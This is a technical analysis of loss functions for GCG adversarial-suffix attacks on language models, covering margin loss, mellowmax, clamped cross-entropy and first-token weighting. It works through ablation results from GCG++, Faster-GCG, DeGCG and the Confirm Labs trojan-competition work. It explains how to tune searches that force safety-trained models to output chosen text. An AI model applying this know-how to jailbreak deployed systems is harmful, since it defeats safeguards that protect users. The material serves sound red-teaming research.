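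A target token that has taken the lead can also lose it. With a threshold near zero, a token that leads by 0.01 logits contributes no gradient, so harm to that token doesn't affect which replacements are shortlisted. Exact evaluation penalises a candidate that puts the token behind, but it treats a candidate that cuts the lead from 3 logits to 0.01 the same as one that leaves the lead unchanged. Leads can therefore shrink over many steps without raising the loss, until most replacements would push some token behind.

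Supporters of the margin loss can answer this with a larger threshold, which keeps a token in the loss until it leads its strongest rival by that amount. Sitawarin and colleagues give the formula with a threshold of zero, but in their experiments they used 0.001 for open models and 1 for GPT models. OpenAI's interface could return different outputs for the same prompt even at a temperature of zero with a fixed random seed, and they noticed that responses became more repeatable as the gap between the top two tokens grew. A lead of 1 logit makes the target 2.7 times as likely as its strongest rival, while a lead of 0.001 makes it only 0.1% more likely, so the smaller threshold does little more than break ties.

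Open models can have the same problem. Straznickas and colleagues forced every target text in the trojan-detection tracks on their own system, but scored 97% and 98% on the competition's leaderboards. They attribute the gap to 16-bit arithmetic, which gave slightly different results with a different batch size. Rounding differences are most likely to flip tokens with very small leads, and a threshold of 0.001 offers little protection because neighbouring numbers in the standard 16-bit format can be much further apart. Between 16 and 32, for example, the spacing is about 0.016.

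Another reason Cakar and colleagues chose a threshold of 5 logits was that they wanted the target's lead to be large enough to remain after the final conversion from mixtures of tokens to actual tokens. At that threshold, the target is about 148 times as likely as its strongest rival.

However, a large threshold brings back some of the problems of cross-entropy. Suppose that all 20 target tokens lead by 0.5 logits with one prompt, while with a second prompt 19 lead by 5 and one trails by 1. Only the first prompt works under greedy decoding. With a threshold of 0.001, the mean margin loss is correctly lower for the first prompt, at 0 compared with about 0.05 for the second. With a threshold of 1, the losses are 0.5 and 0.1, and with a threshold of 5 they are 4.5 and 0.3, so in both cases the search would select the prompt that fails.

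## The case for mellowmax

With cross-entropy or a large margin threshold, averaging the loss over the target tokens can hide one that still scores below a competing token. Mellowmax is meant to prevent this. The argument for it fits greedy decoding well, but the only direct evidence is one small test. At least one public implementation applies mellowmax to different quantities than its advocates proposed.

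### The operator and its weights

Mellowmax comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards which actions to take. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) introduced it as a way to combine the estimated values of several actions into one number between their mean and their maximum. The usual choice, the Boltzmann operator, could make learning unstable. In a small example with two states and two actions, the estimates kept bouncing between two solutions. Mellowmax prevents this because its output never changes by more than the largest change in any input.

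That guarantee matters when an algorithm repeatedly feeds the operator's output back into its own estimates, which GCG doesn't do. Token-substitution searches use mellowmax because it is smooth and adjustable. It reduces to the mean of the target-token scores when $\omega$ is close to zero, because $e^{\omega s_i}$ is then approximately $1 + \omega s_i$. Taking the largest score out of the sum shows how close mellowmax comes to the maximum as $\omega$ grows:

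$$\text{mm}_\omega = s_{\max} + \frac{1}{\omega} \log \left( \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} e^{\omega (s_i - s_{\max})} \right)$$

The expression inside the logarithm lies between $1/H$ and 1, so mellowmax is at most $\log(H)/\omega$ below the largest score. For a 20-token target, this gap can be as large as 3.0 when $\omega$ is 1, but only 0.3 when $\omega$ is 10. For a fixed $\omega$, the maximum gap grows with target length.

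The derivative with respect to each score shows how mellowmax divides the search's effort:

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{mm}_\omega}{\partial s_i} = \frac{e^{\omega s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\omega s_j}}$$

These weights are the softmax of $\omega$ times the scores. They are all positive and add up to one, so improving any target token lowers the loss, but improving the worst one lowers it fastest.

When the scores are cross-entropies, $e^{s_i}$ is $1/p_i$, the inverse of the target token's probability. With $\omega = 1$, mellowmax becomes the logarithm of the mean inverse probability:

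$$\text{mm}_1 = \log \left( \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{1}{p_i} \right)$$

A single small probability has a large inverse, so it can dominate this mean. In the earlier example, mean cross-entropy was lower for a failing prompt, with 19 target tokens at probability 0.99 and one at 0.01, than for a working prompt with all 20 at 0.7. Mellowmax with $\omega = 1$ raises the failing prompt's loss from 0.240 to 1.79 and leaves the working prompt's at 0.357, so the search would choose the working prompt. Any $\omega$ above about 0.18 ranks these two prompts correctly.

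### Why the weakest token should get the effort

Straznickas and colleagues, who proposed mellowmax for GCG, object that the usual loss gives equal weight to improvements in every target token's log-probability. Under greedy decoding, the model won't produce the target if another token is more likely at even one position, however probable the other target tokens are. They therefore started from the idea of optimising only the least likely target token, which means minimising the maximum per-token loss, and then replaced that maximum with mellowmax.

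Cross-entropy gives more gradient to less likely tokens, but its gradient on a target token's own logit is almost the same for a probability of 0.01 as for one in a trillion. Real targets can contain tokens that unlikely. Thompson and Sklar (2024) found in *FLRT* that, for one request that safety-trained models normally refuse, Llama-3-8B assigned a probability of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ to starting its response with "Here" and only $8 \times 10^{-15}$ to starting with "Sure".

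Suppose a 20-token target starts with "Sure" at that probability and the other 19 tokens each have a probability of 0.135. "Sure" receives about 6% of the total gradient on the target logits under mean cross-entropy, and practically all of it under mellowmax with $\omega = 1$. As "Sure" becomes more likely, mellowmax shifts weight to the other tokens without any change of settings.

When "Sure" dominates the loss this heavily, a replacement can make the other 19 tokens much less likely while barely raising the loss, and the search may have to reverse this later. Using the maximum itself would be worse, because its gradient would leave out every other token. Carlini and Wagner had this problem with images when they penalised only the most-changed pixel. Mellowmax with a moderate $\omega$ reduces the problem, since several weak tokens with similar scores share the weight.

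A moderate $\omega$ can still rank two prompts in the wrong order. Suppose the failing prompt gives its weak token a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.01, with a rival token at 0.7 and the other 19 target tokens still at 0.99. With $\omega = 1$, its loss is 0.19, lower than the working prompt's 0.357. Raising $\omega$ to 2 increases the failing prompt's loss to 0.40 and corrects the order.

No value of $\omega$ fixes errors in the token score itself. A target token with a probability of 0.3 can rank first if many rivals share the remaining probability, while one with 0.45 ranks below a rival with 0.5. Cross-entropy is nevertheless higher for the first token (1.20) than for the second (0.80), so even the maximum of the cross-entropies can give a failing prompt a lower loss than a successful one. The margin loss scores both tokens correctly for greedy decoding, and mellowmax can combine margins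 as easily as cross-entropies.

Like summed cross-entropy, mellowmax has a threshold below which greedy decoding is certain to produce the target. If a target token does not rank first, its probability is at most one half, so its inverse probability is at least 2. The inverse probability of every other target token is at least 1, so the mean is at least $1 + 1/H$. When $\omega = 1$, a loss below $\log(1 + 1/H)$ therefore guarantees success. For 20 tokens this threshold is 0.049, which is slightly easier to reach than the mean cross-entropy of 0.035 needed for the same guarantee.

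### The Confirm Labs test

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar developed the mellowmax loss at Confirm Labs, a research group, for the 2023 trojan detection competition. The organisers had trained Pythia models to output particular strings in response to secret triggers, and teams searched for prompts that produced those strings. Straznickas and colleagues write that the improved objective "dramatically increased our optimizer's performance", but they give no separate figures for the objective's effect.

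When a reader asked for data, the team ran ordinary GCG and GCG with mellowmax on 80 target strings, with four different starts for each string. It stopped every run after 50 iterations and counted the run as a failure if the model was not yet producing the string. Ordinary GCG succeeded in fewer than one run in eight, and GCG with mellowmax succeeded in more than one in five.

With 320 runs for each loss, that is fewer than 40 successes against more than 64. If the runs were independent, the gap would be more than two and a half standard errors, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Each string appeared in four runs per loss, so the runs were not fully independent, but the difference is still large enough to take seriously.

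Straznickas and colleagues at Confirm Labs raised a more serious doubt about the result. The organisers had trained the models to resist GCG with a cross-entropy loss, so any different loss might have helped. The team also found it harder to force strings from random starts in the competition's final models than in the development versions, and thought more training of this kind was very likely the reason. Mellowmax may therefore have done better because the models had weaker defences against it. A comparison that included the margin loss, or used models without this training, would help to show whether this explains mellowmax's advantage.

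The team also suspected that the task was just hard enough to make an improvement look large. The test was limited to 50 iterations, a tenth of a typical GCG run, so it mostly shows which loss produces a match early. Ordinary GCG might have caught up by iteration 500.

The team recalled significant improvements with mellowmax in the competition's red-teaming track as well. Its Llama 2 model had not had the same training against GCG. This is the best evidence against the team's own doubt, but it is a recollection without published numbers.

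Straznickas and colleagues also report that tuning GCG's settings cut the average time to force a string from 120 seconds to 17. They list this as a separate improvement, so the speed-up is not evidence for mellowmax.

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare mellowmax with another loss while keeping the rest of the attack the same. In 2026, Ben-Tov and Sharif compared eight proposed improvements, including several changes of loss, but not mellowmax. It is also missing from the list of main losses in their software.

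### What the code combines

Straznickas and colleagues published a formula that combines the cross-entropies (negative log-probabilities) of the target tokens, but they don't state which $\omega$ they used. Many testers are more likely to encounter mellowmax as an option in Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*. The option is off by default, and $\omega$, named alpha in the software, defaults to 1. The documentation credits both Confirm Labs and Asadi and Littman.

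PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.gcg* implements GCG with nearly the same option names and defaults as nanoGCG. When a tester turns on mellowmax, the code reverses the sign of each target token's raw logit and applies mellowmax to the results, without converting the logits to probabilities. It uses this loss both to compute the gradient and to choose among candidates. Because the two programs are so similar, nanoGCG likely does the same.

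Asadi and Littman point out that subtracting a constant from every input to mellowmax lowers the output by the same constant, and they use this to keep the exponentials from overflowing. When the inputs are negated logits, adding 3 to every logit therefore lowers the loss by 3, even though no probability changes. Cross-entropy and the margin loss don't have this problem because they depend only on differences between logits.

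A search can therefore lower the raw-logit loss without making the model more likely to produce the target. Suppose that with one suffix, the logits after "Bananas are" are 12 for the target token "blue" and 10 for "yellow". Another suffix raises them to 15 and 16 and leaves the logits of the other target tokens unchanged. The loss falls because the logit of "blue" has risen, but greedy decoding now picks "yellow".

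Mellowmax on raw logits can also put the most weight on the wrong token. Suppose "Bananas" has a logit of 20 and trails a rival at 22, while "blue" has a logit of 10 and leads its closest rival by 5. If these are the only two target tokens and each has one rival, mellowmax on log-probabilities puts 89% of the weight on "Bananas", the token that is losing. Because "blue" has the lower logit, mellowmax on raw logits puts more than 99.99% of the weight on it, even though it is already winning.

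How often this misleads a search depends on how much the overall level of a model's logits varies between prompts and between positions. The loss may still work reasonably well, because raising a target token's logit makes that token more likely as long as other tokens' logits don't rise equally. But the loss's gradient never directly pushes those other logits down. A test with this code would not test the loss that Confirm Labs proposed.

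Testers can correct the calculation by converting the logits to log-probabilities before selecting those of the target tokens. They can also turn on early stopping, which ends the run once some candidate makes every target token rank first. This option is off by default, so PandaGuard returns the suffix with the lowest recorded loss, which might fail even if an earlier one worked.

### Other ways to weight positions

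Mellowmax gives the most weight to whichever target token scores worst, whereas other methods fix in advance which position gets extra weight. This is usually the first position, because a chat model that refuses typically does so from its first word. Once teacher forcing has supplied "Sure", the rest of an affirmative opening is often much easier for the model to predict.

*Claudini*'s benchmark included one such method, DeGCG, which *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* introduced. The paper tracks the cross-entropy of the first, second, fourth and eighth target tokens during ordinary GCG runs and identifies the first as the main obstacle. It argues that giving all target tokens equal importance adds noise to the harder task of optimising the first. DeGCG therefore begins by optimising only the first token, then uses the resulting suffix to start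 a search on the full target.

An interleaved version alternates between these two stages. It switches when the loss for every current request is below a set level or the stage reaches its step limit. It adds another request to the search only after both the first-token loss and the full loss are low enough on all current requests.

The paper compared DeGCG with ordinary GCG on four 7-billion-parameter chat models, with 500 total steps per method. The table gives judged success rates on held-out requests when both stages used the same model.

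| Model | GCG | DeGCG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 69.4% | 81.1% |
| Starling | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Mistral Instruct | 84.4% | 84.3% |

The gain is largest on Llama 2 Chat, the hardest model to attack with ordinary GCG, and there is no gain on Mistral Instruct. This supports putting more effort into a difficult first token, but it doesn't show that a rule fixed in advance is better than mellowmax, because the paper doesn't include a test of mellowmax. The hardest token may be anywhere in an arbitrary target string, such as those in the trojan competition.

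Cakar and colleagues took a milder approach, keeping all the target tokens in the loss but giving the first one extra weight. This helps when the first token is the weak one, but reduces the weak token's share of the weight when it comes later.

Thompson and Sklar instead reduce the effort spent on tokens that are already likely. In *FLRT*, they clamp each token's loss at $-\log 0.6$, or about 0.51, so it stops falling once the token's probability reaches 0.6. A token with that probability must rank first. Unlike the margin loss, the clamp depends on the token's probability, not on its lead over the most likely alternative.

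The methods divide the gradient among target tokens quite differently. In this example, one of 20 target tokens has a probability of 0.01, and the other 19 all have a probability of 0.7 in one case and 0.55 in the other. The table shows the 0.01 token's share of the total gradient on the target logits.

| Loss | Others at 0.7 | Others at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cross-entropy | 15% | 10% |
| First token weighted five times, weak token first | 46% | 37% |
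| First token weighted five times, weak token later | 13% | 9% |
| Cross-entropy clamped at 0.6 | 100% | 10% |
| Mellowmax of cross-entropy, $\omega = 1$ | 92% | 86% |

The clamp works well when the other tokens are above 0.6 but has no effect when they are just below it. Mellowmax does well in both cases because it has no cut-off.

Although two of the three Confirm Labs authors wrote *FLRT*, its objective doesn't include mellowmax. It takes the ordinary average of the clamped losses over the first few target tokens. For the rest of the response, it trains the prompt to make the model imitate a copy of itself whose safety training has been removed, matching either its output probabilities or its internal activations. The objective also penalises unnatural or repetitive prompts. Thompson and Sklar don't explain why they used a clamp instead of mellowmax. Because *FLRT* makes so many other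 changes, its high success rates are weak evidence about either one.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the clamp on its own, using the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and the MAC search. They scored each suffix by how well it worked on 100 requests not used in the search. The clamp did worse than plain cross-entropy when they optimised each suffix on a single request, but its median score was about one and a half times as high when they used ten requests at once. A search on ten requests has many more target tokens to make likely, so there may be more to gain from ignoring those that already are. However, the ten-request result comes from only seven runs, and the scores measure how well a suffix carries over to new requests, not how quickly the search reaches its target text.

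## What loss shape can and cannot change in the search

GCG's shortlist and final choice both depend only on how the options rank, so some changes that look like improvements to a loss have no effect on the search. A different loss can help only if it changes which replacements are shortlisted or which candidate is chosen.

### Why only the order counts

Suppose a tester replaces the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with $\phi(\mathcal{L})$, where $\phi$ is any function whose slope is always positive. By the chain rule, the gradient entry $G_{t,i}$ for token $i$ at prompt position $t$ becomes

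$$\phi'(\mathcal{L})\, G_{t,i}$$

The factor $\phi'(\mathcal{L})$ is positive, and it is the same for every entry because every entry comes from the same current suffix. The 256 most negative entries at each position therefore stay the same. Exact evaluation also picks the same candidate, since the one with the lowest $\mathcal{L}$ has the lowest $\phi(\mathcal{L})$. With the same random draws, the two searches make the same replacement at every step, apart from rounding errors.

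The sum and the mean of the token losses therefore lead to the same search, and so does maximising the target's probability directly.

Mellowmax's outer logarithm and its divisions by $\omega$ and $H$ also don't affect the order of candidates, so GCG would run identically without them. With $\omega = 1$ and cross-entropy scores, removing them leaves the sum of the target tokens' inverse probabilities, $1/p_1 + \dots + 1/p_H$. Removing the logarithm from summed cross-entropy leaves the product of the same numbers. For GCG, the two losses therefore differ only in whether the search minimises the sum or the product.

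The same reasoning further weakens the vanishing-gradient argument for the margin loss. An attack that changes an image in proportion to the gradient slows down when the gradient shrinks, but GCG would build the same shortlist if every entry of the gradient were a million times smaller, as long as the entries didn't round to zero.

GCG also ignores differences in gradient scale between prompt positions, because it shortlists 256 tokens at each position and then picks positions at random. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) uses this property when it rescales the gradient at each suffix token to length one, which leaves the ranking within each position unchanged.

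What a new loss can change is how much each target token and each rival counts. For any loss that depends on the logits at the target positions, the gradient is

$$G_{t,i} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{u} c_{h,u}\, \frac{\partial l_{h,u}}{\partial e_{t,i}}$$

where $l_{h,u}$ is the logit of token $u$ at target position $h$, $c_{h,u}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit, and $e_{t,i}$ is the one-hot entry for token $i$ at prompt position $t$. The derivatives of the logits come from the model and are the same for every loss. The loss sets only the weights $c_{h,u}$, and only their ratios affect the shortlist.

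With a one-token target and a single rival token, cross-entropy and the margin loss both increase with the logit gap while the target's logit is below the rival's. GCG therefore makes the same replacements with either loss until the target's logit exceeds the rival's. The losses can lead the search in different directions only when there are several target tokens or several rivals.

### Where the scale of the loss matters

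Some variants of GCG use the sizes of gradients or losses as well as their order. In the first version of Faster-GCG, Li and colleagues rank replacements by

$$\hat{g}_{t,i} = G_{t,i} + w\, \lVert W_E[x_t] - W_E[i] \rVert$$

where $x_t$ is the current token at position $t$ and $W_E[i]$ is the embedding of token $i$. The second term penalises tokens far from the current one, with a fixed weight $w$ of 4 or 5 depending on the model. Suppose $w$ is 4, one replacement has a gradient entry of −6 at a distance of 1, and a closer one has −3 at a distance of 0.2. Their scores are −2 and −2.2, so the closer token ranks first. Doubling the loss changes the scores to −8 and −5.2 and reverses the order. Switching to another loss can therefore change how strong the penalty is, unless the tester tunes $w$ again.

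Momentum is another exception. Sitawarin and colleagues tried ranking replacements by an accumulated gradient,

$$m_{k+1} = \mu\, m_k + \nabla \mathcal{L}(x_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the suffix at step $k$ and $\mu$ sets how much of the past to keep. Multiplying the loss by a constant still has no effect, but a transformation with a varying slope gives some steps more influence than others. If the target's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 between two steps, a search that maximises the probability directly gives the later gradient ten times as much extra weight as one that uses its logarithm.

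In T-GCG, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate, multiplying the loss by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. DeGCG switches stages when the loss falls below a threshold, so the threshold has to be chosen for the loss being used. The loss's scale also matters in searches that run gradient descent on mixtures of tokens, because it changes the size of each step. *Claudini* lists an agent-written search of this type that sums the losses so that the learning rate no longer depends on the number of parallel restarts.

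The most common exception is a search for one suffix that works on several requests. Zou and colleagues add up both the gradients and the losses over all the current requests. Transforming each request's loss before adding changes how much that request counts, although transforming the total still changes nothing. Suppose the losses on two requests are 1 and 6, and a candidate changes them to 2 and 5.5. The sum rises from 7 to 7.5, while the sum of squares falls from 37 to 34.25. Whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens also matters if the target texts have different lengths. Averaging halves the influence of a 20-token target relative to a 10-token one.

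### A replacement that divides the losses

For a single request, the losses can still rank a candidate differently when it makes one target token more likely and another less likely. Take the target "Bananas are blue" again, with one rival for each target token. The current suffix gives the three target tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. A candidate doubles the probability of "blue" to 0.02 but lowers that of "Bananas" to 0.4.

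| Loss | Current suffix | Candidate | Actual change | Change the gradient predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cross-entropy | 1.605 | 1.645 | +0.04 | −0.15 |
| Mellowmax of cross-entropy, $\omega = 1$ | 3.53 | 2.88 | −0.65 | −0.68 |
| Summed margin, threshold 0 | 4.60 | 4.30 | −0.30 | −0.70 |

A search that accepts only improvements would reject the candidate under mean cross-entropy and accept it under mellowmax or the margin loss. GCG as published doesn't compare the best candidate in a batch with the current suffix, but the losses would still rank this candidate differently against another that leaves all three probabilities unchanged.

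The last column is the change in each logit gap multiplied by the slope of the loss at the current suffix. "Bananas" loses 2.60 logits against its rival, and "blue" gains 0.70. All three gradients predict an improvement, so the replacement could reach the shortlist with any of the losses. Cross-entropy gives "Bananas" little weight while its probability is 0.9, and the gradient doesn't account for how this weight will grow as the probability falls. Here the choice of loss affects the final selection far more than the shortlist.

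Whether the search should accept the candidate depends partly on how the system generates text. If it samples, the search should reject the candidate, because accepting it would lower the probability of the whole target from 0.81% to 0.72%. Under greedy decoding, neither suffix produces the target, so the choice depends on which one is the better starting point for the next step.

The argument for accepting the replacement is that "blue" is the main obstacle. "Bananas" has fallen behind by only 0.41 logits, which a later replacement might recover, and the total shortfall across all three tokens is smaller than before. The argument against is that two tokens now need fixing instead of one. The model also now gets the first word wrong, when before it wrote "Bananas are" correctly.

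PAL discards candidates that reproduce less of the target than the best ones do. Sitawarin and colleagues reason that a low loss on later tokens is of no use if the model doesn't produce the first token, because those losses are calculated as if it had. They acknowledge that the rule can miss the candidate with the lowest loss on the full target.

The case for accepting the candidate suffix would be stronger if "Bananas" were the weak token and "blue" the one that became less likely. The model would then fail at the first word with either suffix, but the candidate would make that word more likely. None of the three losses reflects this difference, because they treat all target positions alike.

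Whether the search accepts the candidate also depends on the settings. With a margin threshold above about 0.30, the summed margin rises and the search rejects the candidate, because the sum then includes more of the lead that "Bananas" has lost. Under mellowmax, the candidate scores better for any $\omega$ above about 0.04.

Suppose the search accepts the candidate, and the next one again lowers "Bananas" by 2.60 logits and raises "blue" by 0.70. The summed margin would rise from 4.30 to 6.20, so a search using it would stop there. Mellowmax would fall again, from 2.88 to 2.76, even though the probability of the whole target would drop to 0.17% and both words would be far behind their rivals. Accepting the original candidate helps only if a later replacement restores "Bananas" and keeps the gain on "blue". The loss doesn't show whether such a replacement exists.

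### How rough the gradient is

The predictions in the table assume that the model's logits respond exactly as the gradient suggests. In a real search they don't. Li and colleagues explain GCG's shortlist as a first-order Taylor approximation. If $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the current embedding, then replacing token $x_t$ with token $i$ should change the loss by about

$$g_t^\top \left( W_E[i] - W_E[x_t] \right)$$

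The part that involves the current token is the same for every replacement at that position, so ranking by this estimate gives the same order as ranking by the one-hot gradient. The approximation is reliable only when the current and replacement tokens have close embeddings. Embeddings in language models are widely scattered, so Faster-GCG penalises distance. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty, judged success on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 34% to 20%.

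*TAO-Attack* identifies a related problem in how the estimate mixes the direction of a replacement with its size. Suppose one replacement moves the embedding by 1 unit along the direction that lowers the loss, and another moves it by 3 units at 60 degrees to that direction. The estimated improvements are in the ratio 1 to 1.5, so GCG ranks the second replacement higher, although the estimate is less reliable over the longer distance.

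The gradient's ranking of replacement tokens can be far off. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) studied HotFlip, the earlier gradient method, in attacks that plant passages in a search system's document collection. The replacement the gradient ranked first was actually the best one 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. That attack has a different objective from GCG's, so these figures are only a rough guide to what happens with a fixed target text.

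*ADAPT* (2026) uses GCG's gradient estimate to search for prompts that activate a chosen feature inside a language model. It examined where the gradient ranked the replacements that actually lowered the loss. A disproportionate share of them were among the top-ranked tokens, but many others were spread almost evenly through the middle of the ranking. The gradient also favoured certain common tokens more than chance would explain, and consistently undervalued some useful ones.

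These errors limit how much a better-shaped loss can improve the shortlist. A margin or mellowmax loss changes the weights $c_{h,u}$ but uses the same derivatives of the logits as cross-entropy. If those derivatives poorly predict the effect of replacing a token, changing the weights doesn't correct them.

### Searching with a poor gradient or none

Sitawarin and colleagues tested how much GCG++ depends on its gradient by replacing the gradient-based shortlist with randomly sampled token substitutions. They used cross-entropy to choose the best candidate and counted exact matches on 50 requests with Llama-2-7B. After 1,000 steps, the random version succeeded on 78% of requests, compared with 94% for GCG++ with gradients and 56% for the original GCG.

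The lead over the original GCG is weak evidence about the effect of gradients, because both versions of GCG++ used a target text better suited to the model. Comparing the two versions of GCG++ is more useful. The one with gradients had 47 successes and the one without had 39, though an appendix gives 88% instead of 94% for the version with gradients, which would reduce the gap to five requests. GCG++ normally uses the margin loss as well, but at 500 steps it did equally well on this model with cross-entropy. Gradients probably helped, but the search achieved most of its successes without them.

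Random candidates can work if the sample is large enough, even when few replacements lower the loss. If only 1% of all possible replacements do, a random sample of 512 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one, while a sample of 20 has an 18% chance. A shortlist in which 5% of the tokens lower the loss raises the chance to 64% for 20 candidates but can barely raise it for 512. A good shortlist can still offer replacements that lower the loss more, and it becomes more valuable late in a run, when helpful replacements are rarer.

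Ciosek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the gradient at each suffix token from the language model's internal activations, and used this prediction in place of the true gradient to avoid the backward pass. The search still used the true cross-entropy to choose among candidates. They also tried predicted gradients in PGD, an attack that changes the embeddings directly in repeated steps along the gradient. The table shows judged success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of test requests.

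| Model | GCG, exact gradient | GCG, predicted gradient | Ten PGD steps, exact gradient | Ten PGD steps, predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% | 49.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% | 72.1% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% | 35.6% | 3.9% |

Predicted gradients made little difference to GCG, with overlapping confidence intervals on every model, but PGD lost most of its success. The two attacks used separately trained predictors, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but the result fits how each attack uses the gradient. Prediction errors feed directly into every step of PGD, while in GCG they only add weak candidates to the shortlist, and exact evaluation discards those.

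But the GCG runs lasted only 25 steps, so they don't show whether exact gradients would help more in a long run. Ciosek and colleagues also compared both versions with random suffixes, but each suffix was a single draw, with no search. A search that tested random candidates by their true loss would have shown how much each gradient contributed.

The strongest evidence that gradient quality matters comes from Li, Guo and colleagues' *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024). They point out that with a perfect gradient, GCG could take the top-ranked replacement without testing any others. They tried to get closer to a perfect gradient by changing how it travels back through the model. Each transformer block adds the result of its computation to its input, so the gradient flows back both through the computation and straight past it. In most blocks, these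 two parts pointed in partly opposite directions. Halving the part that passes through the computation raised the exact-match rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 54% to 72%, and adding a correction at a middle layer raised it further to 87%. Reducing the part that bypasses the computation instead lowered the rate to zero.

These searches tested only 20 candidates per step, drawn from four shortlisted tokens at each position, so the quality of the shortlist mattered much more than in ordinary GCG. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, GCG matched the target in 73% of cases with these settings and 95% with its usual 512 candidates. Correcting the gradient raised the rate to 94% with 20 candidates, so it helped about as much as the larger sample. A larger sample was not a substitute for the better gradient on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where ordinary GCG reached only 60% with 512 candidates.

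Li, Guo and colleagues kept cross-entropy throughout. Their changes improved the derivatives that come from the model, which changing the loss would not affect. Their result shows that a better shortlist can help a great deal, but it doesn't show that a margin or mellowmax loss would produce one.

For GCG with its usual 512 candidates, the evidence suggests that a new loss could help more by changing the final choice than by changing the shortlist. A direct test would use different losses for the two stages and run every combination from the same starting suffixes. The variant in *Claudini* that used the margin loss for gradients and cross-entropy for selection reached a loss of 1.930, worse than the 1.836 an earlier variant had reached.

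## Speed and success when only the loss is changed

The best-known speed result for the margin loss comes from GCG++. Sitawarin and colleagues report that GCG++ needed about 100 steps to make Llama-2-7B produce the exact target text on half of 50 requests, while GCG needed about 400. After 500 steps, GCG++ had succeeded on 80% of the requests and GCG on 56%. Computing either loss takes almost no time once the model has produced the logits, so fewer steps mean a faster search.

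However, GCG++ changes more than the loss. It also adds a space token to the start of the target text, because Llama-2 strongly tends to start its responses with one and forcing any other first token is much harder. The code skips suffixes it has already tested, and it tests a full 512 candidates at every step. The original GCG code draws 512 and then discards the invalid ones, which leaves it 5–10% short. The fourfold speed-up is therefore weak evidence for the margin loss unless the other changes can be ruled out as the cause.

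### Taking GCG++ apart

Sitawarin and colleagues also made individual changes to plain GCG, including two that they left out of GCG++. The table shows exact-match rates on Llama-2-7B.

| Version | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 56% | 56% |
| GCG with momentum | 46% | 56% |
| GCG replacing two tokens per step | 54% | 68% |
| GCG with the space in the target | 62% | 76% |
| GCG with the margin loss | 34% | 50% |
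| GCG++ | 80% | 88% |

The margin loss had the lowest success rate after both 500 and 1,000 steps. It had succeeded on 17 of the 50 requests after 500 steps and 25 after 1,000, while cross-entropy had succeeded on 28 at both points. The margin loss may therefore have slowed the search without lowering its eventual success rate. A longer run would show whether it catches up with cross-entropy or overtakes it.

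The paper's main text recommends the margin loss because it worked better in the team's tests, but according to the appendix, it helped on two models and not on Llama-2-7B.

A second set of results shows how the loss interacts with the other changes. All of these runs lasted 500 steps.

| Search | Target text | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GCG code | Without the space | 56% | 34% |
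| GCG++ code | Without the space | 78% | 64% |
| GCG++ code | With the space | 80% | 80% |

With cross-entropy, the code changes raise the success rate from 56% to 78%, and adding the space raises it by only two more points. Most of GCG++'s advantage on this model at 500 steps therefore comes from the code changes. Sitawarin and colleagues instead say the target format has the largest effect. That fits the results for plain GCG after 1,000 steps, where the space alone raised the rate from 56% to 76%.

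These minor code changes help a surprising amount. Filling up the batches adds only 5–10% more candidates, and Li and colleagues found that repeated suffixes made up about 6% of evaluations in short GCG runs. Perhaps a search that returns to old suffixes can get stuck in a loop, and so loses more than the repeated evaluations. This would also help explain why plain GCG made no further progress between 500 and 1,000 steps. The ablation can't confirm this because it doesn't test the two code changes separately.

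The margin loss lowers the success rate by 22 points with the original code and 14 with the improved code, but doesn't lower it once the target also includes the space. This suggests that the margin loss does the most harm when the target is hard to force. Without the space, the first target token starts far behind the highest-scoring token and may need many steps to catch up. During those steps, later target tokens can lose most of their leads without raising the margin loss, because the threshold in these runs was only 0.001 logits. A larger threshold might have worked better.

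### Taking the margin loss out of Faster-GCG

The first version of Faster-GCG, from October 2024, gives the opposite result. Li and colleagues started from the complete method and removed one change at a time. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 requests, using 100 steps with 256 candidates each, and three people judged the responses.

| Version | Judged success | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete Faster-GCG | 34% | |
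| Without the margin loss | 28% | 6 points |
| Without greedy sampling | 26% | 8 points |
| Without the distance penalty | 20% | 14 points |
| Without the filter on visited suffixes | 14% | 20 points |

Here, greedy sampling means testing the best-ranked replacements instead of drawing at random from the shortlist. Removing the margin loss hurt performance the least, and Faster-GCG also outperformed GCG when both used cross-entropy. The margin loss may have helped, but most of the gain came from the search procedure.

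The 2026 revision returns to cross-entropy and replaces greedy sampling with random sampling that favours better-ranked tokens. A new ablation covers the three remaining changes, but not the loss. It uses a different set of 100 requests, 500 steps with 64 candidates each, and the average score from two judge models instead of a success rate.

| Distance penalty | Ranked sampling | Visited-suffix filter | Loss | Judged score |
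|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.350 | 58.2% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.309 | 63.9% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.347 | 59.2% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.563 | 42.2% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.268 | 66.0% |

Without the filter, the method does much worse than plain GCG, which has no filter either. This is probably because of the ranked sampling. At the setting used, about 84% of the draws at each position go to the five best-ranked tokens, so the search keeps proposing the same few replacements and can easily return to suffixes it has already tried. It therefore depends on the filter far more than GCG does.

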